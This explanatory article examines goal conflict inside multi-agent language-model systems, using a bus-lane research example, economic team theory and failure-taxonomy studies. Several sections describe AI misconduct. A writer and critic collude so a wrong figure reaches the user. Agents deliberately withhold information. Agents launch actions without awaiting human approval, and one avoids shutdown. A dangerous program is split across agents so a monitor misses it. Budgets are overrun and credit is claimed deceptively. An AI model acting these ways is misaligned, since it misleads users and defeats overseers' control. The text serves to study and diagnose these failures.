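# Internal goal conflict in multi-component AI agent systems

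## How composite agents are built and how their parts can disagree

A composite agent is an AI system in which several language-model agents, each with its own role, work on one assigned task. Anthropic's definition of an agent, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, is "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. A program runs the model repeatedly and lets it use tools such as a search engine or a code editor. In a composite agent, one model usually plans the work, others carry out the pieces, and another checks the results. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) named Claude Research, Claude Code and Grok 4 Heavy among the products that already ran several model instances on one problem. Teams have since become much larger. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes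 a team of 1,000 agents that took 28.7 hours to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Internal goal conflict arises when the parts of a composite agent work towards different goals and the user's task suffers as a result. Such conflict is hard to establish because misunderstandings between parts that share a goal can produce the same bad result.

In a related type of system, each agent serves a different person, so conflict can come from the users' differing goals. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) built four environments of this kind in *Worse Together*, and in all four the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. A composite agent has only one assigned goal, so any conflict has to come from within the agent.

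### One task, from question to report

Suppose a user asks what a city's new bus lanes cost and whether they shortened journeys. Answering this is the assigned goal. The request goes first to the scaffold, the program around the models that sets their roles, passes messages, grants tools and determines which one acts next.

The scaffold first calls the planner. The planner's input contains a role prompt (a standing instruction, here to divide questions into researchable parts), the user's question and a list of available workers. The planner returns two subtasks. One is to find journey times before and after the lanes opened, and the other is to find what the city spent.

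Two searchers now work in parallel. Each sees a role prompt, its own subtask and a search tool. Neither sees the other's subtask, and neither sees the user's original wording unless the planner copied it in. A searcher returns a query, the scaffold runs it and adds the results to the searcher's input, and this repeats until the searcher returns a one-paragraph summary. The searcher may have read forty pages by then, but the next component receives only the summary. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) explains that this keeps the lead agent's limited input free for the main task. It also warns that critical details often disappear after several such handoffs.

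The writer receives the question and the two summaries, and returns a draft. The critic receives the question, the draft, the summaries and a list of criteria, and either accepts the draft or rejects it with reasons. After a rejection, the scaffold calls the writer again. This loop needs a limit. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tests one set-up in which the scaffold delivers the latest answer after three rejections, without further review.

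No component has seen everything. Only the trace, the full record of messages, reasoning, tool calls and results, holds the whole run.

In the bus-lane example, ordinary code decides the next step because the order is fixed. Shen and colleagues ran nearly the same team but placed the critic before the writer. In other systems, a model decides. The main agent in Claude Code, for example, sends out subagents when it needs a large codebase searched. In still other systems, the workers pick tasks from a shared queue. According to *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, most research has fixed the roles and workflows in advance, while agents in real use increasingly interact freely. Findings from fixed pipelines may therefore not apply to these agents.

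### Four arrangements

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) sorts teams by which agents can message which. In the table, *n* is the number of workers and *k* is the maximum number of steps each may take. A single agent makes up to *k* model calls.

| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | How the team reaches a result | Model calls, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each worker with a final aggregator only | The aggregator joins the outputs without comparing them | *nk* + 1 |
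| Centralized | An orchestrator with each worker | The orchestrator divides, reviews and combines over *r* rounds | *rnk* + *r* |
| Decentralized | Every agent with every other | The agents debate for *d* rounds until they agree | *dnk* + 1 |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator with each worker, plus some workers with each other | As in the centralized case, with *p* rounds of exchange between workers | *rnk* + *r* + *p* |

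With three workers taking ten steps each, the independent arrangement needs about 31 calls and a centralized one with two rounds needs about 62, compared with 10 for the single agent.

In an independent team, each searcher would answer the whole bus-lane question alone, and the user would receive both answers, even if they contradicted each other. A centralized team sends everything through the planner, which can notice a contradiction but can also drop a detail that one searcher needed from the other. In a decentralized team, the agents read each other's findings and argue about them. A hybrid team keeps the planner in charge but also lets the searchers share findings directly, such as the fact that the lanes opened in two phases. Martin's team of 1,000 was close to a hybrid. One lead assigned work to 999 helpers, and all of them could claim tasks and leave notes in a shared database.

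The arrangement also determines which component prevails in a disagreement. According to Kim and colleagues, an orchestrator's rules must specify how to combine the workers' outputs, whether the orchestrator may override a worker, whether memory persists between rounds, and when to stop. Arbitration is the general term for deciding which of several competing components determines the next action.

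### Where a component's objective comes from

A component objective is what one part of the system actually works towards. Its most visible source is the role prompt, which is deliberately narrower than the assigned goal. A searcher with the subtask "find the cost" should look for the cost. But the narrow objective can displace the wider one, which Shen and colleagues call goal drift. This can happen to an agent working alone. In their example, a search agent found the actress it needed on its first search, then ran three more searches on the same film. In a team, their typical case is a critic that keeps rejecting answers that already meet the user's need, because it overweights its own objective of admitting only what is beyond doubt.

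Training is the second source of disagreement, and its effect shows when different models behave differently under the same prompt. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model into an exchange game. Each agent had two tasks at a time, each task needed four pieces of information, and other agents held most of the pieces. Senders lost nothing by sharing a piece. Every agent was instructed to cooperate and to maximize the system's overall revenue. Teams of Gemini-2.5-Pro completed 79% as many tasks as a simple cooperative program, while teams of OpenAI's o3 managed 17% and teams of the weaker o3-mini 50%. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave better. The prompt and the rules were the same for all, so the spread came from the models. Some of it reflected differences in skill, and the game's raw scores do not separate skill from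 objective.

The third source is the agent's situation, including its budget, deadline and grader. Martin's scaffold sent the lead agent 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each with encouragement to keep going, and a grader checked every proof the helpers submitted. The reminders and the grader aren't part of any agent's role, but both affect what an agent does next. Similarly, a searcher with two steps left in its budget will return what it has, even if its prompt asks for thoroughness.

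The planner, searchers, writer and critic are often copies of one model. They then differ in their context, meaning the text each has as input, and in the tools and position that the scaffold gives them. Copies can behave very similarly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a run in which 18 of 30 agents, starting work on a game at the same moment, each created a code branch with the same name. But copies do not always cooperate well. All ten agents in each of Yadav and colleagues' runs were copies, and in the worst teams many requests for information went unanswered. A critic that is a copy of the writer is also liable to miss the writer's mistakes.

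### One bad report, four causes

Suppose the bus lanes cost 12 million in two phases, but the report the user receives puts the cost at 7 million, which covers only the first phase. The system could have arrived at that figure in at least four different ways.

The cost searcher may simply have made a mistake when it copied only the first of the two phases listed in a budget document. A single agent could have made the same mistake, and nothing about the team explains it.

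It may be a coordination failure, in which components that share a goal produce a bad joint result because they lack information, act at the wrong time or have no shared convention. Here the journey-time searcher found that there were two phases but left this out of its summary, so the cost searcher returned an accurate cost for the only phase it had been told about. Mentioning both phases in the summary would have prevented the mistake.

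In the third history, the cost searcher found both bills, but the second appeared only in a draft audit. The writer put 12 million in the report. The critic had seen the audit but rejected the report, because it was prompted to allow nothing open to doubt. After two rejections, the writer, which was prompted to produce a report that passes, cut the figure back to 7 million. This is goal conflict, a bad joint result that persists even when every component is informed, because the components' objectives differ.

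The fourth is collusion, in which components that were meant to be independent, to check each other or to compete instead cooperate against the assigned goal. The writer had recorded that the second bill was missing, and it sent the critic a message that another round of searching would use up their shared budget. The critic had also recorded the gap, but it accepted the draft. From outside, collusion is hard to distinguish from a critic accepting everything because nobody gave it proper criteria. Anthropic's guide to coordination patterns describes that failure as common, and it involves no cooperation.

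The colluding pair coordinated very well. They shared information, agreed on a plan and finished on time, but the user still got a wrong number. The pair lacked coherence, which is the degree to which the components' joint behaviour serves the assigned goal. Conversely, two searchers who both read the same audit have coordinated poorly and wasted effort, but the report may still be correct. Measures of coordination can therefore be misleading. When Anthropic set swarms of agents to build a fantasy game, teams of the newer models Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their code changes merged, largely by staying out of one another's files, but the games they produced were still bad.

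### A two-step test

To tell these cases apart, investigators can first give every component the facts it lacked, leave everything else unchanged, and rerun the task several times, because model outputs vary from run to run. If the bad behaviour stops, it was a coordination failure. If it persists, they can keep the added information in place and change the objective of the role in question. If the behaviour stops only after this second change, that points to goal conflict or collusion. If it continues even then, it is probably plain error, or else it comes from training and a new prompt does not change it.

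In the third history, the critic already had the whole audit, so more information would change nothing. A new prompt telling it to accept the best-supported figure if the report states the uncertainty should lead it to accept the 12 million. For the colluding pair, the designer would score the critic on the faults it finds and give it a budget separate from the writer's.

The reasoning behind the test builds on *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), which classifies multi-agent failures as miscoordination, conflict or collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) adds that shared standards and communication protocols can fix miscoordination, whereas conflict and collusion come from the agents' goals. It also treats agents as maximizers that, under certain conditions, will "inevitably gravitate" to bad behaviour if they benefit from it. That seems too strong for a composite agent, where the objective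 causing the problem may be one sentence in a role prompt that an engineer can rewrite, which is why the test has a second step.

Engineers sometimes run the first step, giving agents the information they lack, without calling it a test. An earlier Anthropic project on Fermat's Last Theorem went badly at first because, as Martin recounts, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. A platform that showed every agent which statements still needed proof fixed this, so the problem was a coordination failure. Anthropic's experiments with "hidden profile" tasks are similar. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts that all four held favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were split among individual members. Groups of the model Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of the other models between 17% and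 36%, while a single agent with all the facts scored near 100%. Missing information explains much of that gap, but perhaps not all of it, because the single agent also had no group discussion. A stricter test would give all four members all the facts and let them vote.

Yadav and colleagues come closest to running both steps. Their agents could see who held which piece, which largely rules out ignorance as the cause of failure. The experimenters then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request automatically, o3 teams rose from 17% to 95% of the ceiling, so the model could evidently ask for pieces and submit tasks. When the system made the requests and the agents had to answer them, o3 teams stayed at 15%. Finally, the experimenters changed the objective by adding a 10% bonus for sharing, which led the models that had held back to cooperate.

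The study's conclusion is that several capable models withhold information, and the agents' private reasoning, also examined in the study, contains explicit decisions to do so. The o3-mini results fit this conclusion less well. Teams of o3-mini answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game, but their performance fell from 50% to 17% of the ceiling once the system generated the requests. An agent that works through only part of a long list would also produce that pattern. The bonus changes more than the objective, since it also reminds the agent that sharing matters. Few studies run both steps even this far, so attributing a failed run to goal conflict often depends on one step and someone's interpretation of the trace.

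## Why parts that share a goal can still work against it

Economists and computer scientists have described several ways a group can fail at a goal all its members share. Their models give exact conditions for each kind of failure. An engineer can compare those conditions with a real scaffold, but can't use the models to determine what went wrong in a particular run.

### The same goal with different information

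Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the economic theory of teams, which leaves out private motives. Radner (2018) defines a team as a group of decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may base them on different information. The remaining problem is to work out who should know what, and which rule each member should follow given what it knows.

Suppose the bus-lane report is worth 1 if both searchers use the correct year for the lanes' opening, and 0 otherwise. The lanes opened in 2021 or 2022, with equal probability, and only the first searcher knows which. Without a message, the second searcher has to guess, so the report is worth 0.5 on average. A message raises that to 1, so the team should send it if it uses less than 0.5 worth of time, tokens and space in the second searcher's context. Developers who limit every summary to one paragraph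 have already made this trade-off, usually without calculating it.

The situation is worse if no agent has found the year. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, proves an exact limit for such cases. When several possible worlds would produce the same observations, the team can guarantee a valid action only if one action is valid in all of them. If there are *k* such worlds and each needs a different action, no strategy succeeds more than 1/*k* of the time in the worst case. With ten candidate years, that is 10%. Discussion among the agents doesn't help, because every message comes from what they had already observed. A hint helps only to the extent that it rules out candidates. For example, a reliable one-bit hint that halves the ten candidates raises the limit to 20%.

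Heng also tested the prediction on GPT-6 Sol, using 40 tasks in which a hidden event left three possible answers. The model solved 12 to 17 of them, and neither longer reasoning nor an added verifier raised its score significantly above chance. The model solved all 40 when one sentence stated the missing fact.

The limit assumes that the team makes no new observations. Most workers in a composite agent have tools, and a search result is a new observation, so the limit applies only when no available query would distinguish between the candidates. But the limit also applies to each component separately. For example, the cost searcher that missed the second phase of the bus lanes could not use a fact that only the journey-time searcher had.

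### Shared output and private effort

Team theory assumes that everyone tries as hard as the goal requires. Bengt Holmström dropped that assumption in his 1982 article on moral hazard in teams. Moral hazard is the temptation to do less than one's part when others can't observe it. Holmström considered workers who bear the burden of their own effort while their employer sees only the team's total output.

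Two workers choose efforts *e*₁ and *e*₂, and their output is *e*₁ + *e*₂. Effort *e* imposes a burden of *e*²/2 on the worker. The surplus, meaning output minus both burdens, is greatest when each effort is 1. Output is then 2, the burdens add up to 1, and the surplus is 1.

If the workers split the output equally, each gets half of what its extra effort produces but bears all of the cost. Worker 1 therefore maximizes (*e*₁ + *e*₂)/2 − *e*₁²/2 and stops at an effort of 0.5, as does worker 2. Output falls to 1, total cost to 0.25 and the surplus to 0.75. Larger teams achieve a much smaller share of the possible surplus. Ten workers with equal shares put in 0.1 each and produce a surplus of 0.95 out of a possible 5.

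No other way of dividing the output solves this. To choose an effort of 1, a worker must gain a full unit from each extra unit of output. Two workers would need to gain two units between them, but there is only one to divide. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) points out that this argument covers only smooth sharing rules. The full proof also covers rules with sudden jumps. No one can tell from a shortfall in output who caused it, so a rule that deters every worker has to cut everyone's pay, and the cuts would have to add up to more than the lost output.

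The workers can reach the optimum if they are willing to leave some of the output undistributed. Suppose each receives 0.6 if output reaches 2, and nothing otherwise. If one worker puts in 1, the other gains by matching it, since the effort costs 0.5 and earns 0.6. The pair then keeps only 1.2 of the 2 it produces. Under the same rule, it is also possible that neither works, because reaching 2 alone would cost 2. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that such contracts do not generally work when the workers dislike risk. Better measurement of output can also help. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, a team can be efficient and distribute all its output in almost all cases if that output has enough separately measurable dimensions. By that condition, two dimensions are enough for three or more workers who each choose a single level of effort.

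Holmström's problem is easier to solve for software agents. Their reward is a number that nobody has to pay out, so a designer can credit each agent with the whole output. Worker 1 then maximizes *e*₁ + *e*₂ − *e*₁²/2 by choosing an effort of 1, and worker 2 does the same. The credits add up to 4 on an output of 2, which does no harm. Many agents also have no private cost of effort unless the designer creates one, for example by penalizing long reasoning.

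The problem comes back when a designer divides a fixed amount of credit. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that rewarding agents according to their judged contribution invites free-riding and deceptive claims of credit. Agents may also disguise their work so that others can't take it over. A similar problem arises with resources that really are scarce, such as a shared allowance of search calls, because one agent's use leaves less for the others.

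### Finding out which agent made the difference

Giving every agent full credit creates a credit-assignment problem, because the searcher that found the decisive audit gets the same reward as the searcher that found nothing. In a team of 100 agents whose contributions vary independently and by the same amount, each agent accounts for 1% of the variation in the shared reward. Training can still work, but it needs far more runs for the other 99% to average out.

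David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed a more informative signal, the difference reward:

*D*ᵢ = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z* without *i*)

Here *z* stands for everything the components did and *G* for the value of the joint result. The second term is the value that would have remained without component *i* if all the others had done the same. Component *i* can't influence that term, so any action that raises *D*ᵢ raises *G* by the same amount. In the two-worker example, worker 1's difference reward is *e*₁, so worker 1 has the right incentive and its reward no longer depends on how well worker 2 performs.

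A difference reward measures how much value the result would lose if one component were removed. These rewards need not add up to the result's total value, and they are poor measures of merit. If two searchers find the same essential audit, removing either one changes nothing, so each gets 0. If the report needs one figure from each searcher and is worthless without both, each gets the report's full value.

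The second term is also hard to calculate for a team of language models. Rerunning the task without one searcher may lead the planner to divide the work differently, which changes what the other components do. Leaving part of a component's work in place is worse, because it can punish cooperation. Suppose a searcher tells a colleague about the second phase of the bus lanes, and the evaluator then deletes only the searcher's final summary. The report is still correct, so the searcher gets 0. It would have got 1 if it had kept the fact to itself. To avoid this, the evaluator has to delete the searcher's messages too and estimate what the colleague would have written without them.

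### The over-strict critic

The reward for a component's narrow role can be wrong even when credit is easy to assign. Suppose accepting a draft is worth +1 to the user if the draft is right and −1 if it is wrong, and rejecting it is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that the draft is right, accepting it has an expected value of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. The system should therefore accept every draft with *p* above 0.5.

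The designer, worried about errors, penalizes the critic 1 for each wrong acceptance and 0.05 for each rejection. If *p* is the probability that a draft is correct, the expected penalty is now 1 − *p* for accepting it and 0.05 for rejecting it, so the critic accepts only when *p* is above 0.95. A draft with *p* = 0.9 is worth +0.8 to the user, but the critic rejects it because the expected penalty is 0.1 for accepting it and only 0.05 for rejecting it.

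If all values of *p* from 0 to 1 are equally common, a critic with the right threshold earns the user 0.25 per draft on average. The strict critic earns 0.0475, about a fifth as much. More information would not help, since the critic already has the exact value of *p*, so this counts as goal conflict under the two-step test. The designer can remove it by raising the penalty for a rejection to 0.5.

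Whether a critic is too strict depends on the user and the scaffold. For a user who loses 19 times as much from a wrong report as they gain from a right one, 0.95 is exactly the right threshold. The scaffold matters because it determines what happens after a rejection. If the writer can revise the draft, revising lowers the payoff by 0.02, and the new version will be right 95% of the time, then rejecting is worth 0.88, compared with 0.8 for accepting. An engineer who sees a critic reject a good draft therefore needs to know what the rejection led to before calling it a conflict.

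Heng separates three properties that a score for critics should cover. A validator is safe if it never accepts anything invalid, it makes progress if it accepts something whenever a valid option exists, and it is complete if it accepts everything valid. A critic that rejects every draft is safe but useless, yet it gets the best possible score if designers count only wrong acceptances.

### Agents that would each wait for approval

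Corrigibility is an agent's readiness to let humans correct it or switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that agents can be corrigible individually but not as a group. Testing components one at a time is therefore not enough to show that a team has the good properties of its members.

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced a game in which an agent can act, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. The agent is unsure how valuable the action is, while the human knows the value but sometimes makes the wrong choice. If the agent waits, the human will probably block a harmful action but may also block a good one. If the agent's belief about the value follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², it prefers to wait when *μ* lies between −*σ*²/2*β* and *σ*²/2*β*, where *β* measures how erratic the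 human is. With *σ* and *β* both equal to 1, the agent waits if it expects a value between −0.5 and 0.5. Outside that range, it is confident enough to decide by itself.

In the two-agent example, a firm has two advertising campaigns, one agent for each, and a manager who can stop either campaign. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget and earns 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. Both agents have the same goal, the firm's profit, but each expects 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other's. The table gives the profit each agent expects for the firm, with agent 1's figure first.

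| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps its campaign** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other campaign is not an option, each agent prefers to wait, by 0.49 to 0.48. When both campaigns are possible, the only pure Nash equilibrium (a combination of definite choices that neither agent can improve on by changing only its own) is for both agents to launch without approval. Launching first prevents the manager from running the other campaign alone, which the agent expects would lose money.

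These agents are not a team in Radner's sense, because they have common interests but different beliefs. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) had already noted that agents with the same preferences can conflict if they disagree about what those preferences are. This could be seen as only a coordination failure, and in the advertising example sharing evidence could fix it. If both agents came to expect 0 from each campaign, with the same uncertainty as before, launching would no longer be the best reply to a launch.

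Shared beliefs are not always enough, though. Suppose both agents expect 0.4 from each campaign and know that running the two together adds another 0.15. Either agent would wait if the other were not launching, since 0.4 is below 0.5. But if the other campaign is going ahead, launching adds 0.55, so the agent prefers to launch. Launching without approval is therefore still an equilibrium, even though the agents share a goal and beliefs.

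Agrawal and colleagues also prove that any number of corrigible agents form a corrigible group if the value of the joint action is exactly the sum of the separate values. Each agent's choice then has no effect on what the others contribute, so their contributions cancel out of its decision. In other two-agent cases, the test is how much value an agent's action adds when the other agent also acts. This quantity has the same form as Wolpert and Tumer's difference reward.

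Real scaffolds match this model only in part. The negative result is relevant to them because values rarely add up exactly in a composite agent. A cost figure and a journey-time figure are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, and two copies of one figure are worth less. But in the model, agents choose simultaneously without communicating, while most scaffolds run components in sequence and pass messages between them. Communication helps in some games and not in others. An earlier version of Agrawal and colleagues' paper describes two countries' cyber-defence agents that get 6 each if both wait and 3 each if both act. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the agents would only need to assure each other that they will wait. In the advertising game, agent 1 would launch even if it were certain that agent 2 was waiting, because it expects 0.41 from launching and 0.39 from waiting.

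In the model, the human knows the true value of every option. If the human also never made mistakes, waiting would never be worse than acting. But actual reviewers often know less than the agents they supervise. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that this difference in knowledge alone can lead an agent to avoid shutdown in optimal play, even when it is assisting a perfectly rational human.

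The easiest assumption for a scaffold to remove is that agents can bypass the manager. If the scaffold withholds the launch tool until a person approves, no agent can launch early, even if it expects to gain from doing so. This works only if the agents have no other way to get the same result. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) changes the agents' objectives instead. It ranks them strictly, so that no gain on a lower objective can make up for a loss on a higher one, and it extends its guarantee to agents that the first agent creates. An orchestrator that starts its own subagents would need a guarantee that covers them too.

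### Safe agents in an unsafe team

*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about safety. In its model, a system is safe if it never runs a program from some dangerous set. The proof needs only very simple agents. A sender transmits one fixed number and stops. A receiver runs a dangerous program if it receives its own trigger number, and otherwise stops.

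Sender 1 and receiver 1 are each safe alone, because the sender runs nothing and the receiver gets no message, but together they run the dangerous program. This also means that no list of approved agents can determine which pairs are safe. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four would have to be on the list, but that would wrongly count sender 1 and receiver 1 as a safe pair.

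The receiver passes when tested alone only because the test leaves out the messages it would get in a team. A stricter standard would require an agent never to run a dangerous program, whatever messages arrive. If every agent met that standard, no agent in the team would run one. Testers can't try every message, but they can at least include hostile and unexpected ones.

Even the stricter standard has a gap. Franco and Gershenson split a dangerous program into two steps, neither of which is in the dangerous set, and give one step to each agent. A monitor that sees only one agent's requests has nothing to block, even if it can recognize every dangerous program.

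A composite agent is easier to monitor than a crowd of agents from different companies, because one operator runs the scaffold and can read the whole trace. A monitor that sees every agent's context can treat the team as one larger agent, but that larger agent has far more possible states. If one agent can be in 1,000 different states, three agents can be in a billion combinations, and an exhaustive check may have to go through them all. These worst-case results don't show how often an ordinary team does something dangerous. Franco and Gershenson accept that people may be able to build safe agents, and deny only that complete verification is possible.

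### Checks that pass one at a time

Correctness has a similar problem, which Heng analyses as whether locally valid pieces fit into one consistent whole. Suppose the two searchers and the writer must each choose a year. One check requires the searchers to use the same year, and another requires the cost searcher and the writer to use the same year. A third requires the writer's year to differ from the journey-time searcher's, because someone wanted a before-and-after comparison. Any two of these requirements can be met together, but not all three. If the agents compare only the options each would accept, every pair can agree even though the report is impossible to write. Comparing the years they actually chose would expose the contradiction.

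A theorem from database research shows that pairwise checks are enough if the connections between the agents' shared information form a tree, with no closed loops. A chain from planner to writer to critic meets this condition. So does a centralized team, provided that the orchestrator holds every fact the workers have in common rather than seeing only one-paragraph summaries. Loops can also hide errors in translation when each conversion looks plausible by itself. If one agent converts metres to millimetres, the next divides by 25 instead of 25.4 to get inches, and a third converts back to metres, a length of 1 metre returns as 1.016.

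Agents can also exceed a limit that applies to the whole team even when each one checks it correctly. Suppose two agents share a budget of 10 and have spent nothing. Each checks that a purchase of 6 is within the budget, and together they spend 12. In Heng's experiments on a task that allowed 20 command runs, ordinary teams exceeded the limit in all five trials. When the agents could see the running total, they still exceeded it in four out of five. When the scaffold blocked the 21st command or gave each agent a fixed quota, no team exceeded the limit.

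That remedy requires a rule that a program can check and a record that the program keeps up to date. Rules about budgets, permissions and file versions usually meet these requirements. A program usually can't check whether a draft answers the user's question, so the scaffold has to leave that decision to a critic, and the result depends on how the designer set the critic's penalties.

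## What execution records show about failures in multi-agent frameworks

Researchers have labelled well over a thousand traces of multi-agent runs to find out what goes wrong. Most of the failures look like ordinary mistakes or poor design. A small share could be goal conflict, but a trace rarely contains enough evidence to tell.

### The MAST taxonomy

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), built from runs of seven open-source frameworks. ChatDev and MetaGPT simulate software companies staffed by agents. HyperAgent has a planner that directs specialized coding agents, and in AppWorld a supervisor directs agents that each operate one service, such as Gmail or Spotify. The other three, AG2, Magentic-One and OpenManus, are general-purpose. Six of the seven, running on GPT-4o and Claude 3, failed 41% to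 87% of their tasks, though the benchmarks differed too much to rank the frameworks.

Starting without any categories, the annotators read about 150 traces from five of the frameworks, noted every problem, and merged their notes into 14 failure modes. Three of them then labelled the same five traces separately. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.24. They rewrote the definitions and tried two new sets of five traces, with kappas of 0.92 and 0.84. The paper reports a kappa of 0.88, which is the average of those two scores, so it appears to depend on ten traces.

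OpenAI's o1 model labelled the remaining traces. Its agreement with the human labels on the last five traces had a kappa of 0.77. About one in six of the labels it assigned was wrong, and it missed 23% of those the humans had assigned. The conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* expanded the collection to more than 1,600 traces. The shares below come from the April 2025 version, which covers just over 200.

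The last column is a judgement based on the definitions. Nobody has rerun these tasks with the two-step test, which first supplies the missing information and then changes the objective.

| Failure mode | Share of labels | Could it be goal conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| **System design** | **41.8%** | |
| Repeats a step | 17.1% | Unlikely, often due to rigid turn-taking |
| Violates the task's requirements | 11.0% | Usually error or an unclear prompt |
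| Doesn't recognize that the task is finished | 9.8% | Unlikely |
| Loses earlier conversation | 3.3% | No, information is missing |
| Violates its role | 0.5% | Yes |
| **Coordination between agents** | **36.9%** | |
| Acts against its own reasoning | 14.0% | Usually error |
| Guesses instead of asking | 11.7% | Unlikely, information is missing |
| Drifts off the task | 7.2% | Sometimes |
| Restarts the conversation | 2.3% | No |
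| Withholds information | 1.7% | Yes |
| Ignores another agent's input | 0.2% | Yes |
| **Verification** | **21.3%** | |
| Stops too early | 7.8% | Sometimes |
| Checks little or nothing | 6.8% | Usually poor design |
| Checks wrongly | 6.7% | Sometimes |

The failure modes most likely to involve goal conflict are violating a role, withholding information and ignoring another agent. Together they make up 2.3% of the labels. The percentages fit a total of 601 labels, which would mean 3 cases of violating a role, 10 of withholding information and 1 of ignoring another agent. With so few cases, a few labelling mistakes could change this share a lot.

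The paper also contains a second breakdown, apparently from an earlier stage of the work, in which the same three modes make up 12.3%. A looser definition of conflict would raise the April figure to 24% by adding drifting off the task, stopping too early and checking wrongly, all of which can result from a component's own objective. All these figures are upper limits, because an agent can do any of these things by mistake. They are also shares of labels, not of failed runs, since one trace often has several labels.

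### A withheld username

Cemri and colleagues label one of the AppWorld traces as withheld information, but that label describes little of what happened. The supervisor told the phone agent to log in with an email address as the username. The phone agent looked up the phone app's instructions, which list the account's phone number as the username. It tried the email address anyway, got an error, and asked the supervisor for the correct username and password. It never mentioned the phone number. The supervisor didn't ask what form the username should take, the logins kept failing, and the task failed.

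The phone agent had no obvious incentive to withhold the username format. It also failed to use the format in its own login attempt, which suggests that it overlooked the line stating it or missed its relevance. The first step of the two-step test would be to add the format to the supervisor's context and rerun the task. If the login then succeeded, the cause would be that the supervisor lacked information, even though another agent already had it.

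More information doesn't always fix a failure. A user asked ChatDev for a standard Wordle game with a daily five-letter word, and the agents wrote one with a small fixed word list. The researchers then asked explicitly for a new random word each day and no fixed word bank, but ChatDev produced a fixed list again, along with some new bugs. The second request roughly corresponds to the first step of the test, and the bad behaviour persisted. That alone doesn't establish a conflict, because a model that can't follow the request would fail in the same way. Cemri and colleagues attribute the failure to how the framework interprets users' requests.

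The researchers also warn that different causes can leave similar traces. If an agent doesn't use a fact it needs, another agent may have withheld it, the agent itself may have ignored it, or the scaffold may have dropped it from an overlong context. Some failure modes often occur together, with correlations of up to 0.63, and the researchers suspect that a model labelling the traces may confuse them.

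### Repairing ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair ChatDev and AG2 by rewriting prompts and reorganizing their teams of agents. They kept the model and the user's request the same, so any improvement had to come from the design. In ChatDev, clearer role descriptions raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points. An extra check on whether the program met the user's overall aim raised it by 15.6 points. Many failures remained, and the researchers concluded that reliable teams need deeper changes to their organization, communication and checking.

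The gains are good evidence that design matters, but they don't distinguish goal conflict from other causes of failure. A clearer role description both gives an agent information and changes its objective. The extra check is just as ambiguous. ChatDev's existing reviewers mostly looked at things like whether the code compiled and had comments, which could mean that they had the wrong objective or that the workflow lacked a necessary test.

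### Finding the agent and the step responsible

Failure attribution means finding the agent and step that caused a run to fail. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), the Who&When benchmark of 2025 formalized this task and supplied annotated logs. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses 184 logs, apparently the same ones, from two multi-agent systems that ran on GPT-4o. All 184 runs failed, so they can't show how often the same mistakes occur in successful runs.

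Researchers report both step accuracy, which is how often a method finds the right step, and agent accuracy, which is how often it names the right agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that agent accuracy is the coarser measure, because a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. If three agents each act ten times, a random guess would be right about the agent a third of the time and about the step one time in 30.

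Language models have trouble finding the faulty step in long, repetitive logs. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) replaced them with a small program that scores each step and generates no text. It found the faulty step in the Who&When logs more often than methods based on language models, and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. AgenTracer, another successor, is a language model trained specifically for attribution. Part of its training data came from runs with inserted faults, so the right answer was known in advance.

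In many runs, though, which step caused the failure depends on how "cause" is defined. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) corrects one action, lets the run continue, and checks whether it now succeeds. Several steps in one run can pass this test. Suppose the journey-time searcher in the bus-lane example leaves out the second phase, the cost searcher then reports the cost of only one phase, and the critic accepts the report. Correcting any of the three could make the run succeed. Who&When uses the earliest critical error, which here is the journey-time searcher's.

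*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead looks for the earliest step after which the run can no longer succeed. Until the critic accepts the report, it could still send the report back for another search, so by this definition the critic is responsible.

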